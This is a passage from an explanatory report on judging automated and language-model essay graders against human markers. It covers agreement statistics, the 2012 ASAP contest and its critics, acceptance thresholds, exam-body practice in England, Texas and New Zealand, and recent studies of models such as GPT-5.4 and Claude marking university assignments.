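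They also tried linear weights, which make a disagreement of two marks count twice as much as a disagreement of one, instead of four times as much. On question 1, linear weighted kappa hardly changed, from 0.61 with the mean to 0.60 with the sum, while unweighted kappa fell from 0.53 to 0.35. Linear weights are therefore a good choice for comparing work marked on different scales. In the 100-essay example, the automated grader still falls short with linear weights, as kappa is 0.49 for the two markers and 0.43 for A and the grader.

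The spread of marks in the class has an even larger effect. Doewes and colleagues describe two sets of 1,000 marks that are nearly all 9s and match on 996 essays. QWK is only 0.49, because the few disagreements are about as large as the few differences between essays. The low figure is informative, though some authors call this result the kappa paradox. When almost everyone gets a 9, two markers who wrote 9 by habit would agree just as often, so the marks are poor evidence that either marker can tell a good essay from a bad one.

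In another example, Doewes and colleagues kept the number of agreements the same but changed where they fell on the scale. QWK was 0.60 when most of the agreed marks were near the middle and 0.86 when they were moved to one end. The move left the remaining essays further from the bulk of the class, which increased the overall spread.

Skewed or bunched marks are common. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of English essays by graduate students, found that both people and language models gave marks close to their own averages. For this reason, it reported agreement to within one mark alongside QWK. That is sensible, but bunching makes agreement to within one mark high for almost any marker, so the human–human figure should be reported for this statistic at least as much as for QWK.

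These effects complicate comparisons of QWKs from different studies. They matter much less when the tester calculates machine–human and human–human QWK on the same essays and scale, because the spread of the class's scores then affects both. A grader's habit of avoiding extreme scores still affects only its own QWK, as it should.

### What "substantial" agreement means

Many papers label kappa and QWK values in words, usually with the terms of Landis and Koch (1977), who called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of automated marks for argumentative essays, uses almost the same bands for QWK but warns that QWK is sensitive to the distribution of marks and the definition of the scale.

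By these labels, the same marks from A and B show "substantial" agreement according to QWK but only "fair" agreement according to Cohen's kappa (0.36). Reducing the scale to pass or fail would lower the QWK label from "substantial" to "moderate" without any change in anyone's judgement.

The labels also don't depend on how closely human markers agree on the task. An automated grader with a QWK of 0.65 is labelled "substantial" whether two markers would reach 0.50 or 0.85 on the same essays. A reader who has the human–human figure learns nothing more from the label. Doewes and colleagues, who reproduce the labels, say that no single value of kappa can be universally acceptable.

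### Comparing both with the same kind of mark

Even the right statistic can mislead if the tester compares the automated grader and the markers with different targets. Comparing the grader with the average of two marks, but the markers with each other, gives the grader an easier task, as the ELLIPSE example showed.

Suppose human marks have a reliability of 0.70, so two markers' marks correlate at 0.70, and an automated grader's marks correlate at 0.80 with the true scores. A single marker's marks would correlate at √0.70, or 0.84, with the true scores, so the grader is worse than a marker. The grader's marks correlate with one marker's at 0.80 × √0.70 = 0.67, which is below 0.70 and so ranks the grader correctly. But the average of two markers' marks has a reliability of 0.82, and the grader's marks correlate with that average at 0.80 × √0.82 = 0.73, so the grader seems to beat the human–human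 figure of 0.70.

The table shows the effect of averaging more marks. The last column gives the correlation for one more marker, whose mark is not in the average.

| Human marks averaged | Automated grader against the average | One more marker against the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The automated grader is behind in every row. It appears to be ahead only if someone compares its figure from a lower row with the 0.70 at the top. Loukina and colleagues found the same rise in a simulation that compared one grader with the average of up to 50 markers. As the number of markers grew, the grader's measured performance approached its known agreement with the true scores, although its marks never changed.

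Testers can also make the opposite mistake by comparing a marker with an average that includes that marker's own mark. At a reliability of 0.70, a marker's correlation with the average of two markers would be 0.92, because the marker supplied half of that average. Even a perfect automated grader would have a correlation of only 0.91 with the same average.

With two markers, the simplest fair method is to use single marks throughout. The tester calculates the automated grader's agreement with A and with B, averages the two, and compares the result with the agreement between A and B. With three markers, the tester can compare both the grader and C with the average of A and B, then repeat this leaving out A and then B instead of C. If the grader can be compared only with an official average, the tester can use the reliabilities to calculate the agreement expected between another marker and that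 average, as Uto does. Here it is √(0.70 × 0.82), or 0.76.

The tester should also round both sets of marks in the same way. The comparison is not quite fair if markers must give whole marks but the grader can give 2.6. It is also unfair if each marker chooses among six marks while the grader has to predict the sum of two markers' marks, which can take eleven values.

### The 2012 ASAP contest

The best-known comparison between automated graders and human markers contains several of these mistakes. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, sponsored it as the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), which gave the dataset its name. One part was a public competition for programmers. In the other, nine testing companies, including ETS and Pearson's scoring business, ran their own systems on the same essays.

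Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported the companies' results at a conference in April 2012. The data consisted of 22,029 pieces of writing by American school students, in response to eight questions from six states. The companies received 60% of the pieces, with human marks, to train their systems. The results come from a separate test set of 4,343 pieces, with 304 to 601 for each question.

Shermis and Hamner concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones. The University of Akron's press release went further, announcing "virtually identical levels of accuracy" and saying that software was sometimes more reliable than people. An American headline called the study a win for the "robo-readers".

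Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, objected to the study in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), which first appeared in 2013. He reproduces the study's figures and points out that Shermis and Hamner measured human–human agreement by comparing the two markers with each other, but machine–human agreement by comparing each system with the resolved score, which was the official mark. The states did not all produce it in the same way.

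| Question | How the official mark was made | Human–human QWK | Median QWK of the nine systems | Range for the nine systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of two marks | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.82 |
| 2, content and style | First marker's mark | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | First marker's mark | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| 3 | Higher of two marks | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
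| 4 | Higher of two marks | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| 5 | Higher of two marks | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.82 |
| 6 | Higher of two marks | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| 7 | Sum of two marks | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| 8 | Combined marks, some settled by a third reader | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 to 0.73 |

The median system beat the human–human figure in five of the nine rows, so the headline had some basis. But people and systems were measured against the same target only on question 2, where the official mark was the first marker's. The second marker agreed with the first better than any of the nine systems did on exact agreement, kappa, QWK and correlation, for both marks given on that question. This is the study's best evidence on whether the systems could replace a marker, although it covers only one question.

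Perelman's sharpest complaint is about questions 3 to 6, where the official mark was the higher of the two markers' scores. He compares the systems to a job applicant who knows the employer will check each score against the higher of two earlier scores, and so rounds up when in doubt. A rival who doesn't know this will look less reliable. The average marks fit his account. On question 5, the two markers averaged 2.31 and 2.35, the official marks averaged 2.51, and the systems' averages were between 2.44 and 2.54.

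The analogy is not quite right, because Shermis and Hamner compared the markers with each other, not with the higher mark, so not rounding up did not lower the markers' agreement. The systems' advantage was that they were compared with the higher of two marks, which contains less random error than a single mark. If errors follow a bell curve, taking the higher mark removes about a third of the error variance, while averaging removes half. In the earlier example, the automated grader that got 0.67 against one marker would get 0.70 against the higher of two, the same as the markers got against each other. Perelman is therefore right that the rule favoured the systems, though less than a sum or average would have.

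Uto later calculated the QWK that one more human marker would get on the ASAP questions. On questions 1 and 7, where the official mark was a sum, this marker would get 0.78, while the median systems got 0.78 and 0.77. On question 8 the marker would get 0.70, and the median system got 0.68. The comparison is approximate, because Uto's figures come from a different selection of the ASAP essays and the states used a special rule for question 8. But it suggests that the systems' apparent advantage on these three questions largely disappears under a fair comparison, with the systems doing about as well as the marker. Perelman's stronger suggestion that people were more reliable overall rests mainly on questions 2, 3 and 4.

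The choice of statistic also affected the result on question 1, where the median system was ahead of the markers on QWK but had only 44% exact agreement, against 64% for the markers. Perelman counts figures like this in the markers' favour. But this comparison was also unequal, and this time it favoured the markers, because they chose from six marks while the systems had to predict a sum between 2 and 12. On question 7 the sum could take 25 values, and exact agreement was 28% for the markers and 12% for the median system.

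Perelman also objects that the study reported no significance tests. Nine systems, nine sets of marks and five statistics give 405 figures, and some of the highest will be due to chance, so the median system is a safer guide than the best one on each question. He adds that five of the eight questions asked for little more than a paragraph, with average lengths of 99 to 173 words, and that the states marked questions 3 to 6 for understanding of a text, not for writing. The results on these questions are therefore weak evidence about longer essays, whichever agreement statistic is used.

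Shermis defended the work, and Inside Higher Ed quoted him in 2013 as saying that "we're at least doing some research" and that his critics were doing rather little. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, and said the companies had let him test their software only on that condition. Others could use his work to take the analysis further. Perelman (2017) writes in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* that Shermis later disputed the importance of the higher-mark rule, and that Shermis's 2014 journal article on the contest was more qualified and ended with a long list of limitations. The team also released the marks from seven of the nine systems.

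It is legitimate to measure automated graders against the official marks, but the human markers needed to be measured against the same marks. Bennett and Zhang re-examined the results in 2016 and also concluded that the human markers had been more reliable. Bennett worked at ETS, which had entered one of the nine systems, so he had no obvious reason to favour that conclusion.

In 2015 the authority that runs Australia's national school tests made a stronger version of the original claim when it proposed to mark the tests' essays by computer. Its report stated that every system in the American contest had agreed with human markers more closely than the markers agreed with each other. Perelman checked this against the published tables for the Lexile Writing Analyser, one of the systems the authority had tried. The Analyser agreed with the markers less closely than they agreed with each other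 on every question and every statistic, except QWK and correlation on question 8.

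## Deciding whether an automated grader is good enough

A fair comparison produces two agreement figures, such as 0.63 for the human markers and 0.52 for the automated grader, but someone must still decide whether the grader is good enough to use. Testing companies and exam bodies have mostly relied on a few fixed thresholds. Newer methods also allow for random error in the human marks, or for the small number of essays in a typical test.

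### The 2012 thresholds

The best-known thresholds come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of ETS. (Joanna Williamson, who wrote Ofqual's working paper, is a different person.) They set three statistical tests for an automated grader:

- Its QWK with human marks should be at least 0.70.
- That QWK should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human markers.
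- Its average mark should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. For subgroups of students, such as speakers of a particular first language, the limit is 0.10.

The automated grader in the 100-essay example fails the first test, with a QWK of 0.52. It narrowly fails the second, because its QWK is 0.11 below the two human markers' QWK of 0.63, and passes the third easily. But a second human marker would also fail the first test, with that QWK of 0.63.

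Casabianca and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the 0.70 threshold. The square of 0.70 is about 0.5, so at that level the automated marks account for roughly half of the variation in the human marks. But random error in the human marks limits how closely any grader can match them, so the threshold is much harder to reach on some essays than on others.

The next table shows how hard the first two tests are to pass. It uses correlations instead of QWK, and the last three columns give correlations with the true scores.

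| Human–human correlation | One human marker | Grader 0.10 below the human–human figure | Grader at exactly 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

When human markers correlate with each other at less than 0.70, a grader must be better than a marker to reach the floor of 0.70, and at 0.50 it must be almost perfect. When they correlate at more than 0.80, the floor is easy to reach, and the limit on the drop from human-human agreement is the stricter test. Even then, a grader can pass both tests while following the true scores clearly less well than a human marker does.

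That concession made more sense for the framework's main intended use, in which the automated grader is a second marker and its mark is combined with a person's. Ofqual's Williamson notes that the 2012 paper includes the caveat that "more stringent criteria may be advisable" for a grader that works alone. Under the framework, evaluators should also gather evidence about what the grader measures and how its use affects students, so passing the three tests was never meant to be enough. People often quote the thresholds without mentioning the caveat or the other evidence.

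### Measuring against the true score

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which corrects for the markers' random error, compares the grader's errors with those of someone who knows nothing about the essays and gives each one the average mark:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between automated and human marks − error variance) / (variance of human marks − error variance)

The top of the fraction estimates the average squared difference between the automated marks and the true scores, and the bottom estimates the variance of the true scores. A perfect grader gets 1, and one that gives every essay the average mark gets 0.

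To estimate the error variance, the tester needs two independent human marks on some of the essays. The error variance is half the average squared gap between the two markers. In the 100-essay example, the average squared gap is 0.48, so the error variance is 0.24. The average squared gap between the grader and A is 0.45, and A's marks have a variance of 0.65. PRMSE is therefore 1 − (0.45 − 0.24)/(0.65 − 0.24), or 0.49.

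The double-marked essays must resemble the rest. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question with a PRMSE of 0.25 but a QWK of 0.86. One set of essays cannot produce both figures, so the double-marked sample was probably unusual.

PRMSE can also mislead when it is used to compare a grader with a person. A single marker in the example has an average squared error of 0.24, which gives a PRMSE of 1 − 0.24/0.41, or 0.41. The grader's PRMSE is higher, although its marks correlate with the true scores at only 0.71 and a marker's at 0.79. This happens because PRMSE penalises marks that are too spread out, and random error spreads out a person's marks. If the tester moves each set of marks towards the average by the amount that gives the highest PRMSE, the figure rises to 0.51 for the grader and 0.63 for the marker. These adjusted figures are the ones to use when comparing a grader with people.

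To study how high PRMSE should be, Casabianca and colleagues deliberately made good automated marks less accurate. They started with the picture-description task from the English test for schoolchildren, on which the automated marks had a PRMSE of 0.99. They added random noise, shifted the average or stretched the scale, then recalculated each student's result and checked whether it put the student in the same performance level, out of four, as the human marks did.

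The task made up less than 5% of the marks on the full test, and even heavy damage did little harm. The harm was greater on a shortened version, where the task made up 8.7%.

| Change to the automated marks | PRMSE | Students placed in the same level as by human marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 98.8% |
| Some random noise | 0.79 | 97.6% |
| More random noise | 0.60 | 95.8% |
| Still more random noise | 0.53 | 90.5% |
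| Higher average | 0.66 | 92.2% |
| Stretched scale | 0.68 | 98.7% |

The last two rows have almost the same PRMSE, but one change moved many more students than the other, so a single PRMSE threshold cannot guarantee a particular effect on results. Casabianca and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.70 unless other evidence supports the marks. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would also consider how much of the total comes from the automated marks and what is at stake for the student.

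The study covered only one task, which was easy to mark and supplied under a tenth of the total marks. A threshold of 0.70 looks too low when one essay determines a student's whole grade, because there are no other questions to reduce the effect of the grader's errors.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Some studies test whether machine–human agreement differs significantly from human–human agreement and, if it doesn't, conclude that the grader is as good as a person. This is a mistake, because a result that is not significant means only that chance could explain the difference. With few essays, chance could explain even a large difference, so a grader can pass more easily when it is tested on fewer essays.

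A non-inferiority test avoids this. The tester first chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable shortfall. The grader passes only if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall is within the margin, so an imprecise study counts against the grader instead of in its favour.

Suppose a college cares only about who passes. A second marker makes the same pass or fail decision as the first on 80% of essays, and the automated grader matches the first marker on 75%. Out of every 100 essays, there are 15 on which only the second marker agrees with the first and 10 on which only the grader does. The college will accept a grader whose agreement rate is up to 10 percentage points below the second marker's.

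| Essays | Grader's shortfall | 95% interval | Significantly worse than the marker? | Within the 10-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | −5 to 15 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 2 to 8 | Yes | Yes |

Both rows describe the same grader. After testing it on 100 essays, a careless tester would claim that it was as good as a person, although it might be 15 points worse. Testing it on 1,000 essays shows that it is a little worse than a person but good enough for this college.

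The 0.10 limit from 2012 could serve as a margin, but testers usually apply it to the estimate alone and ignore the interval. In the 100-essay example, a drop of 0.11 fails and a drop of 0.09 would have passed, but 100 essays are too few to distinguish between them. If all the correlations are around 0.70, testers need about 200 essays for a four-in-five chance of showing that a grader exactly as good as a marker is within the 0.10 margin. For the same chance with a grader that is really 0.05 worse, they need about 1,000.

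The margin can't come from statistics, because it depends on how many changed results a college would tolerate in exchange for cheaper or faster marking. The college should decide this before it sees the data. Otherwise it is tempting to choose whatever margin the grader meets.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) built a margin of this kind into *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They designed the test for researchers who want to replace people with a language model in any labelling or rating task. It needs at least three people who have all judged the same items, but perhaps 50 to 100 items can be enough.

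Suppose three markers, A, B and C, have marked a set of essays. The tester first sets C aside and checks, for each essay, whether the automated grader or C came closer to the marks that A and B gave. A tie counts for both. Suppose the grader does at least as well as C on 70% of the essays, and C does at least as well as the grader on 75%. The tester subtracts a margin from C's share and tests whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the result. The tester then repeats the process for A and B, and corrects for the repeated testing. The grader is accepted if it passes against at least half of the markers.

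The margin represents the time and money the grader saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, since experts cost more. In the example, the grader's share is 5 points below C's. With 100 essays, the lower limit for this difference is about −17 points, before the correction for repeated testing. The grader therefore wins with a margin of 0.2 but not 0.1.

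This is an improvement on a bare significance test, and the comparison is fair because it measures the grader and C against the same markers. But a margin of 0.2 is generous for exams. If there were no ties, a grader could be further from the other markers than C was on 59% of essays and still be within the margin, and the expense of hiring experts gives students little reason to accept worse marking.

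The test also counts only how often the grader comes closer, not by how much, so a grader that is slightly closer than C on most essays but wildly wrong on a few could pass. Like mean absolute error, the test favours marks bunched in the middle of the scale. Testers who use it for essay marks should therefore also report QWK and the full table of marks.

### When the human markers are poor

A bad grader can pass any of these comparisons with human markers if the markers agree poorly with each other. Diederich and colleagues' unguided readers correlated with each other at 0.31, so a rule that allows a drop of up to 0.10 from the human correlation would accept a grader that correlated with them at only 0.21.

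Something similar happened with a set of difficult essays in Texas, which the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes. These were essays on which the state's automated grader had low confidence in its own marks. For grammar and spelling in grade 4, the two human markers had a QWK of 0.33, and one of the grader's two models had a QWK of 0.28 with the first marker. A drop of 0.05 or so is well within the limit, but nobody should want either set of marks to decide a child's result. (Texas did not use the automated marks for these essays.)

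An absolute floor stops a grader from passing when the human markers agree too little. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.31, even a perfect grader could reach a correlation of only 0.56 with a single marker's scores, so no grader could pass a floor of 0.70. The markers would be to blame for that failure, but it would still be a useful warning that their marks are a poor basis for training a grader, testing one or making decisions about students. The exam body should first improve its mark scheme and marker training, or average several people's marks, and then test the grader again.

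However, if a college is going to mark the essays anyway, and can only choose between an inconsistent person and a slightly more consistent automated grader, rejecting the grader does not help the students. The college needs the relative test to decide whether to replace the person, and the absolute test to decide whether marks of this quality should count for much at all.

A fixed minimum for machine–human QWK depends on both the reliability of the human marks and the performance of the grader, so a college whose grader falls below it can't tell from that result whether to improve the grader or the markers. Separate requirements would be better. The college could require a minimum reliability for the human marks, then test whether the grader performs within a chosen margin of a single marker.

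### England

Ofqual does not let exam boards use AI alone to decide a student's mark in the qualifications it regulates, even if the grader passes every test above. This is because the regulations require human judgement in marking, and because AI carries risks of bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency. Ofqual announced this position in 2024 and restated it in January 2026 in Williamson's paper.

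One regulation requires boards to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's answer. Williamson points out that a board using a neural network might be unable to show that it had done so, since the system could be basing its mark on only the first half of the essay. A high QWK would not rule that out if the first half was usually a good guide to the second.

The paper supports research into other uses, especially checking human marking. For example, an exam board could have both AI and a person mark each essay, and send essays with large disagreements to another examiner. The grader would then need to be good at finding doubtful marks, which is a lower bar than replacing the examiner. Ofqual has left open how much human involvement would be enough if AI did more of the marking.

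### Texas

In spring 2024, Texas's state reading and writing tests for grades 3 to 8 and two high-school courses produced about 9.7 million written answers. An automated grader alone marked about 72% of them, and people marked the rest. The state's report is unusually helpful because it publishes human–human agreement figures beside the machine–human ones.

The human baseline comes from a random sample of about 9% of the essays, or between 29,600 and 42,100 in each grade. Two people marked each essay without seeing the automated mark, giving 0 to 3 marks for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar and spelling. The official mark is the sum of their two marks, unless those differ by more than one, in which case an expert's mark counts double.

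The Texas Education Agency used the 2012 limits of 0.10 and 0.15. It also required exact agreement to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the human–human figure, a rule from an earlier group of American states. The grader in the 100-essay example would pass that rule, since its exact agreement was higher than B's. For the summed marks, which had no directly comparable human–human figure, Texas required only a QWK of at least 0.70 and an average within 0.15 standard deviations.

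That floor is too low for summed marks, which contain less random error than single ones. The right comparison would be with the sum of two other people's marks. Nobody collected those marks, but the expected agreement between two such sums is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the agreement between two single markers. The table's "second pair" columns use this formula, and its other figures are the state's QWKs.

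| Grade | Conventions: two markers | Conventions: second pair | Conventions: automated grader | Ideas: two markers | Ideas: second pair | Ideas: automated grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
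| 8 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The automated grader is level with or slightly ahead of a second pair of markers in 15 of the 16 comparisons, never by more than about 0.03. That is a very good result, though comparing the grader with the "two markers" columns would make it seem far better than people. For ideas in grade 9, by contrast, a grader could have met the state's minimum while falling 0.21 short of a second pair.

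The state's comparisons of single marks support the same conclusion. The grader has two models for each trait. Texas trained one to predict the first marker's marks and the other to predict the second marker's. The first model's QWK with the first marker ranged from 0.03 below to 0.04 above the QWK between the two human markers, and the second model's QWK with the second marker was 0.03 to 0.07 above it.

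The data slightly favour the grader in two ways. On average, about 17% of the sampled essays in each grade had also been used to train or check the grader, and the analysis left out answers that the system or the markers had flagged as blank, off topic or otherwise unusual. Texas also reports results for a smaller set of essays not used in training, but warns that the figures for agreement between human markers are too high there because the set consisted mainly of essays on which the two markers had agreed.

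Human markers marked the essays on which the automated grader had low confidence. On these essays, the grader's QWK with the official marks was below 0.70 in 14 of 16 cases. The human markers also did worse on them, with a QWK 0.27 lower on average than in the random sample. So the confidence measure identifies essays that are hard to mark, and the good figures in the table are a better guide to the grader's performance on ordinary essays than on these.

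Texas has since added a check where errors matter most. Since December 2025, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026), it has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level. The latest report devoted to automated scoring listed beside the agency's *Technical Digest* covers spring 2024, and agreement may have changed with newer questions and newer versions of the grader. Like Texas, the California Department of Education publishes figures for both agreement between human markers and agreement between AI and people, in separate sections of its technical report.

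### New Zealand

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) has used an automated grader alongside human markers for its literacy writing test since 2025, as its *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* explains. The test is part of a literacy requirement, and students usually first take it at about 14 or 15. In a pilot on about 35,000 answers from September 2024, NZQA found that the grader and human markers agreed about 80% of the time on whether the student had reached the standard.

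NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, gave the human–human figure. New Zealand's public broadcaster reported him as saying that 80% was the same as if people did the marking (RNZ, 2025). NZQA's *Embracing AI in student assessments* (2025) called the tool "just as reliable as human markers". If two people and the grader marked the same answers and every pair agreed on 80% of them, the claim is fair for this one decision. If the human figure came from another year or another set of answers, the claim is much weaker.

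If the grader and the markers each passed 60% of students, they would agree on 52% of answers by chance, compared with the 80% observed. Disagreement on 20% of 35,000 answers also means that about 7,000 answers would get different verdicts. That is a lot for a test that students need to pass, even if a second human marker would have disagreed just as often.

In May 2025, when more than 55,000 students took NZQA's test, people double-checked over a third of the automated grader's results, concentrating on those near the pass mark. NZQA says that 43 experienced markers did this without seeing the automated marks, and that they also marked every answer graded with low confidence. When a marker and the grader disagreed, the human mark counted.

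Having people check only the answers scored near the pass mark is a sensible way to protect students, because those are the only answers where a small error changes the result. But they are also the answers on which the grader and people are most likely to disagree, so an agreement figure based on them would make the grader look worse than it is across the whole test.

Outside reviewers have examined the system several times. ClearPoint (2025), a technology company, reported "substantial agreement" with expert markers but referred readers to the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER) for the authoritative statistics. NZCER (2026) recommended that NZQA investigate six outliers, and NZQA has since added checks meant to send such essays to a person. A further review by NZCER (2026) covered one round of tests from 2025 and one from 2026. NZQA says this review found no substantial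 differences in machine–human agreement by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic group, and confirmed that the system was fit for purpose.

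## What studies of language-model graders show, with and without a human baseline

Texas publishes human–human agreement beside its machine–human figures, but many researchers who test language models as essay markers report only machine–human agreement. Readers can sometimes find the human–human figure elsewhere, because the researchers used essays that other people had already double marked. Otherwise, readers have to work out which conclusions depend on that figure.

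### Sixty-five studies and no human figure

In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Hongli Li and colleagues gathered 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 that compared marks from models such as GPT-4 with human marks. The QWK values they took from 38 of the studies ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and the correlations they took from another 22 ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. They did not calculate an average, partly because some studies reported dozens of figures for different models and prompts while others reported only the best one.

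For each study, Li and colleagues recorded characteristics such as the students' level of education, as well as the machine–human agreement, but not the human–human agreement. They point out that low machine–human agreement could be due to "poor human ratings", but they also compare the figures with the usual minimum of 0.70 and note that many fall short.

Readers need the human figures to judge which graders in this range are good. A QWK of 0.50 with a single marker would equal human–human agreement on the ELLIPSE essays but would be far below the 0.85 that two markers reached on one ASAP question. If a grader's errors are unrelated to the markers' errors, the QWK of 0.97 at the top of the range requires human marks with a reliability of at least 0.97², or 0.94. Few essay marks are that reliable, so either that study had unusually reliable marks or the grader's errors were related to the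 markers' errors.

Li and colleagues also noticed higher agreement in studies of standard datasets such as ASAP than in studies of classroom essays. This may reflect how the essays were marked by humans rather than how well the models cope with standardised tests. A standard dataset often has two trained markers for each essay, while a classroom essay usually has one teacher, so the same grader could get a higher agreement figure on the standard dataset even if it marked both equally well.

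A figure near zero is just as ambiguous without other evidence. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) found QWKs between −0.04 and 0.02 for several models on Italian university essays. The models might have been useless, or the human marks might have been mostly noise. But the study also ran each model three times, and the three sets of marks from the same model mostly showed no statistically significant agreement with each other. A grader that cannot reproduce its own marks will agree poorly with any marker, so the models probably caused the low QWKs, however reliable the human marks were.

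*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, an abstract for an April 2026 conference, reports a kappa of 0.73 to 0.75 between GPT-4o and human marks. The researchers call this "near-human" but give no figure for agreement between human markers. Agreement fell to −0.05 when they took the context out of the prompts and removed human oversight. This fall is easier to interpret because, if the human marks were about equally reliable both times, the change in procedure must have caused it. *Comparing English Essay Scoring*, from the same conference, reports a correlation of 0.58, described as "promising", between GPT-4o and human marks on 1,244 essays by learners of English, but also gives no separate figure for agreement between human markers.

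### Three models at three universities

Corsi and colleagues ran a much more careful test, but it still depends heavily on the missing figure. They collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities had marked for students' degrees. Three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked every assignment in March 2026 without seeing any marked examples. The researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best prompt for each model, and measured agreement on the other 608. They used separate assignments because the best of 27 results on the same essays is usually better than the model would achieve on new ones.

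Each assignment had only one official mark, so the researchers took their figure for agreement between human markers from older studies, mainly Dracup's 1997 correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory psychology units. The table shows the best model at each university. The last two columns give the model's correlation divided by the square root of the correlation between human markers, treating rank correlations as ordinary ones.

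| University | Assignments tested | Best model | Rank correlation with official marks (95% interval) | Correlation with true scores if two markers correlate at 0.47 | Same, if they correlate at 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | GPT-5.4 | 0.67 (0.55 to 0.76) | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Nottingham | 138 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 (0.32 to 0.58) | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.43 (0.34 to 0.51) | 0.63 | 0.45 |
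| *One human marker* | | | | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The borrowed range is too wide to show how GPT-5.4 compared with a human marker at Cambridge. GPT-5.4 could have been almost perfect and far better than a marker, or far worse than one. The Cambridge assignments were all exam essays, so a better comparison may be Laming's range of 0.47 to 0.72 for university exam answers that two people marked blind. By that standard, GPT-5.4 was anywhere from slightly worse to much better than a second marker.

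At the other two universities, the best model falls just below the borrowed range, so it looks worse than a second marker whichever figure applies. This evidence is fairly strong but not conclusive, because both intervals extend above 0.47 and Dracup found lower correlations on optional units. The assignments came from 50 modules, some of which were probably optional.

Corsi and colleagues conclude that a model's performance at one university does not predict its performance at another. GPT-5.4's correlation with the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge and 0.34 at Manchester Metropolitan. Differences in the reliability of those marks could explain this gap on their own only if reliability were about four times as high at Cambridge, for example 0.90 against 0.23. Marks were also more spread out at Manchester Metropolitan, which normally makes them more reliable. So GPT-5.4 probably did mark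 the Cambridge work better, though how much better is unclear.

Comparisons between prompts are more reliable, because each prompt's results were checked against the same human marks. The full mark scheme moved Gemini's marks an average of 1.3 points further from the official ones and made almost no difference to the other two models. A longer mark scheme may not improve grading, so its effect is worth testing.

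### Flattened marks and shared errors

The weighted average of the three models' marks (the ensemble) had a slope of 0.27 when plotted against the official marks, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.31. Two assignments whose official marks were 10 apart typically had ensemble marks fewer than 3 apart. Marking error alone would give a slope of 0.47, even using the lowest borrowed figure for agreement between human markers, so the ensemble probably does compress the differences between assignments to some extent.

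The spread of the marks supports this. If reliability were 0.47, the standard deviation of a perfect grader's marks would be 69% of that of the human marks. Gemini's was only 46% at Cambridge, so its marks were bunched even by that standard. Claude's was 83% at Nottingham, which might be reasonable.

The researchers told the models to avoid bunching their marks and to use the full scale, but this did not make any of them more accurate. They also spread out Claude's marks after correcting its average harshness. This raised its QWK from 0.46 to 0.49, but it also increased the average distance from the official marks from 6.7 points to 7.6.

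The researchers also argue that universities cannot rely on one model to check another, because the models share errors. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with an expected 19% if their errors had been independent. The errors still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78 after the researchers controlled for the human mark.

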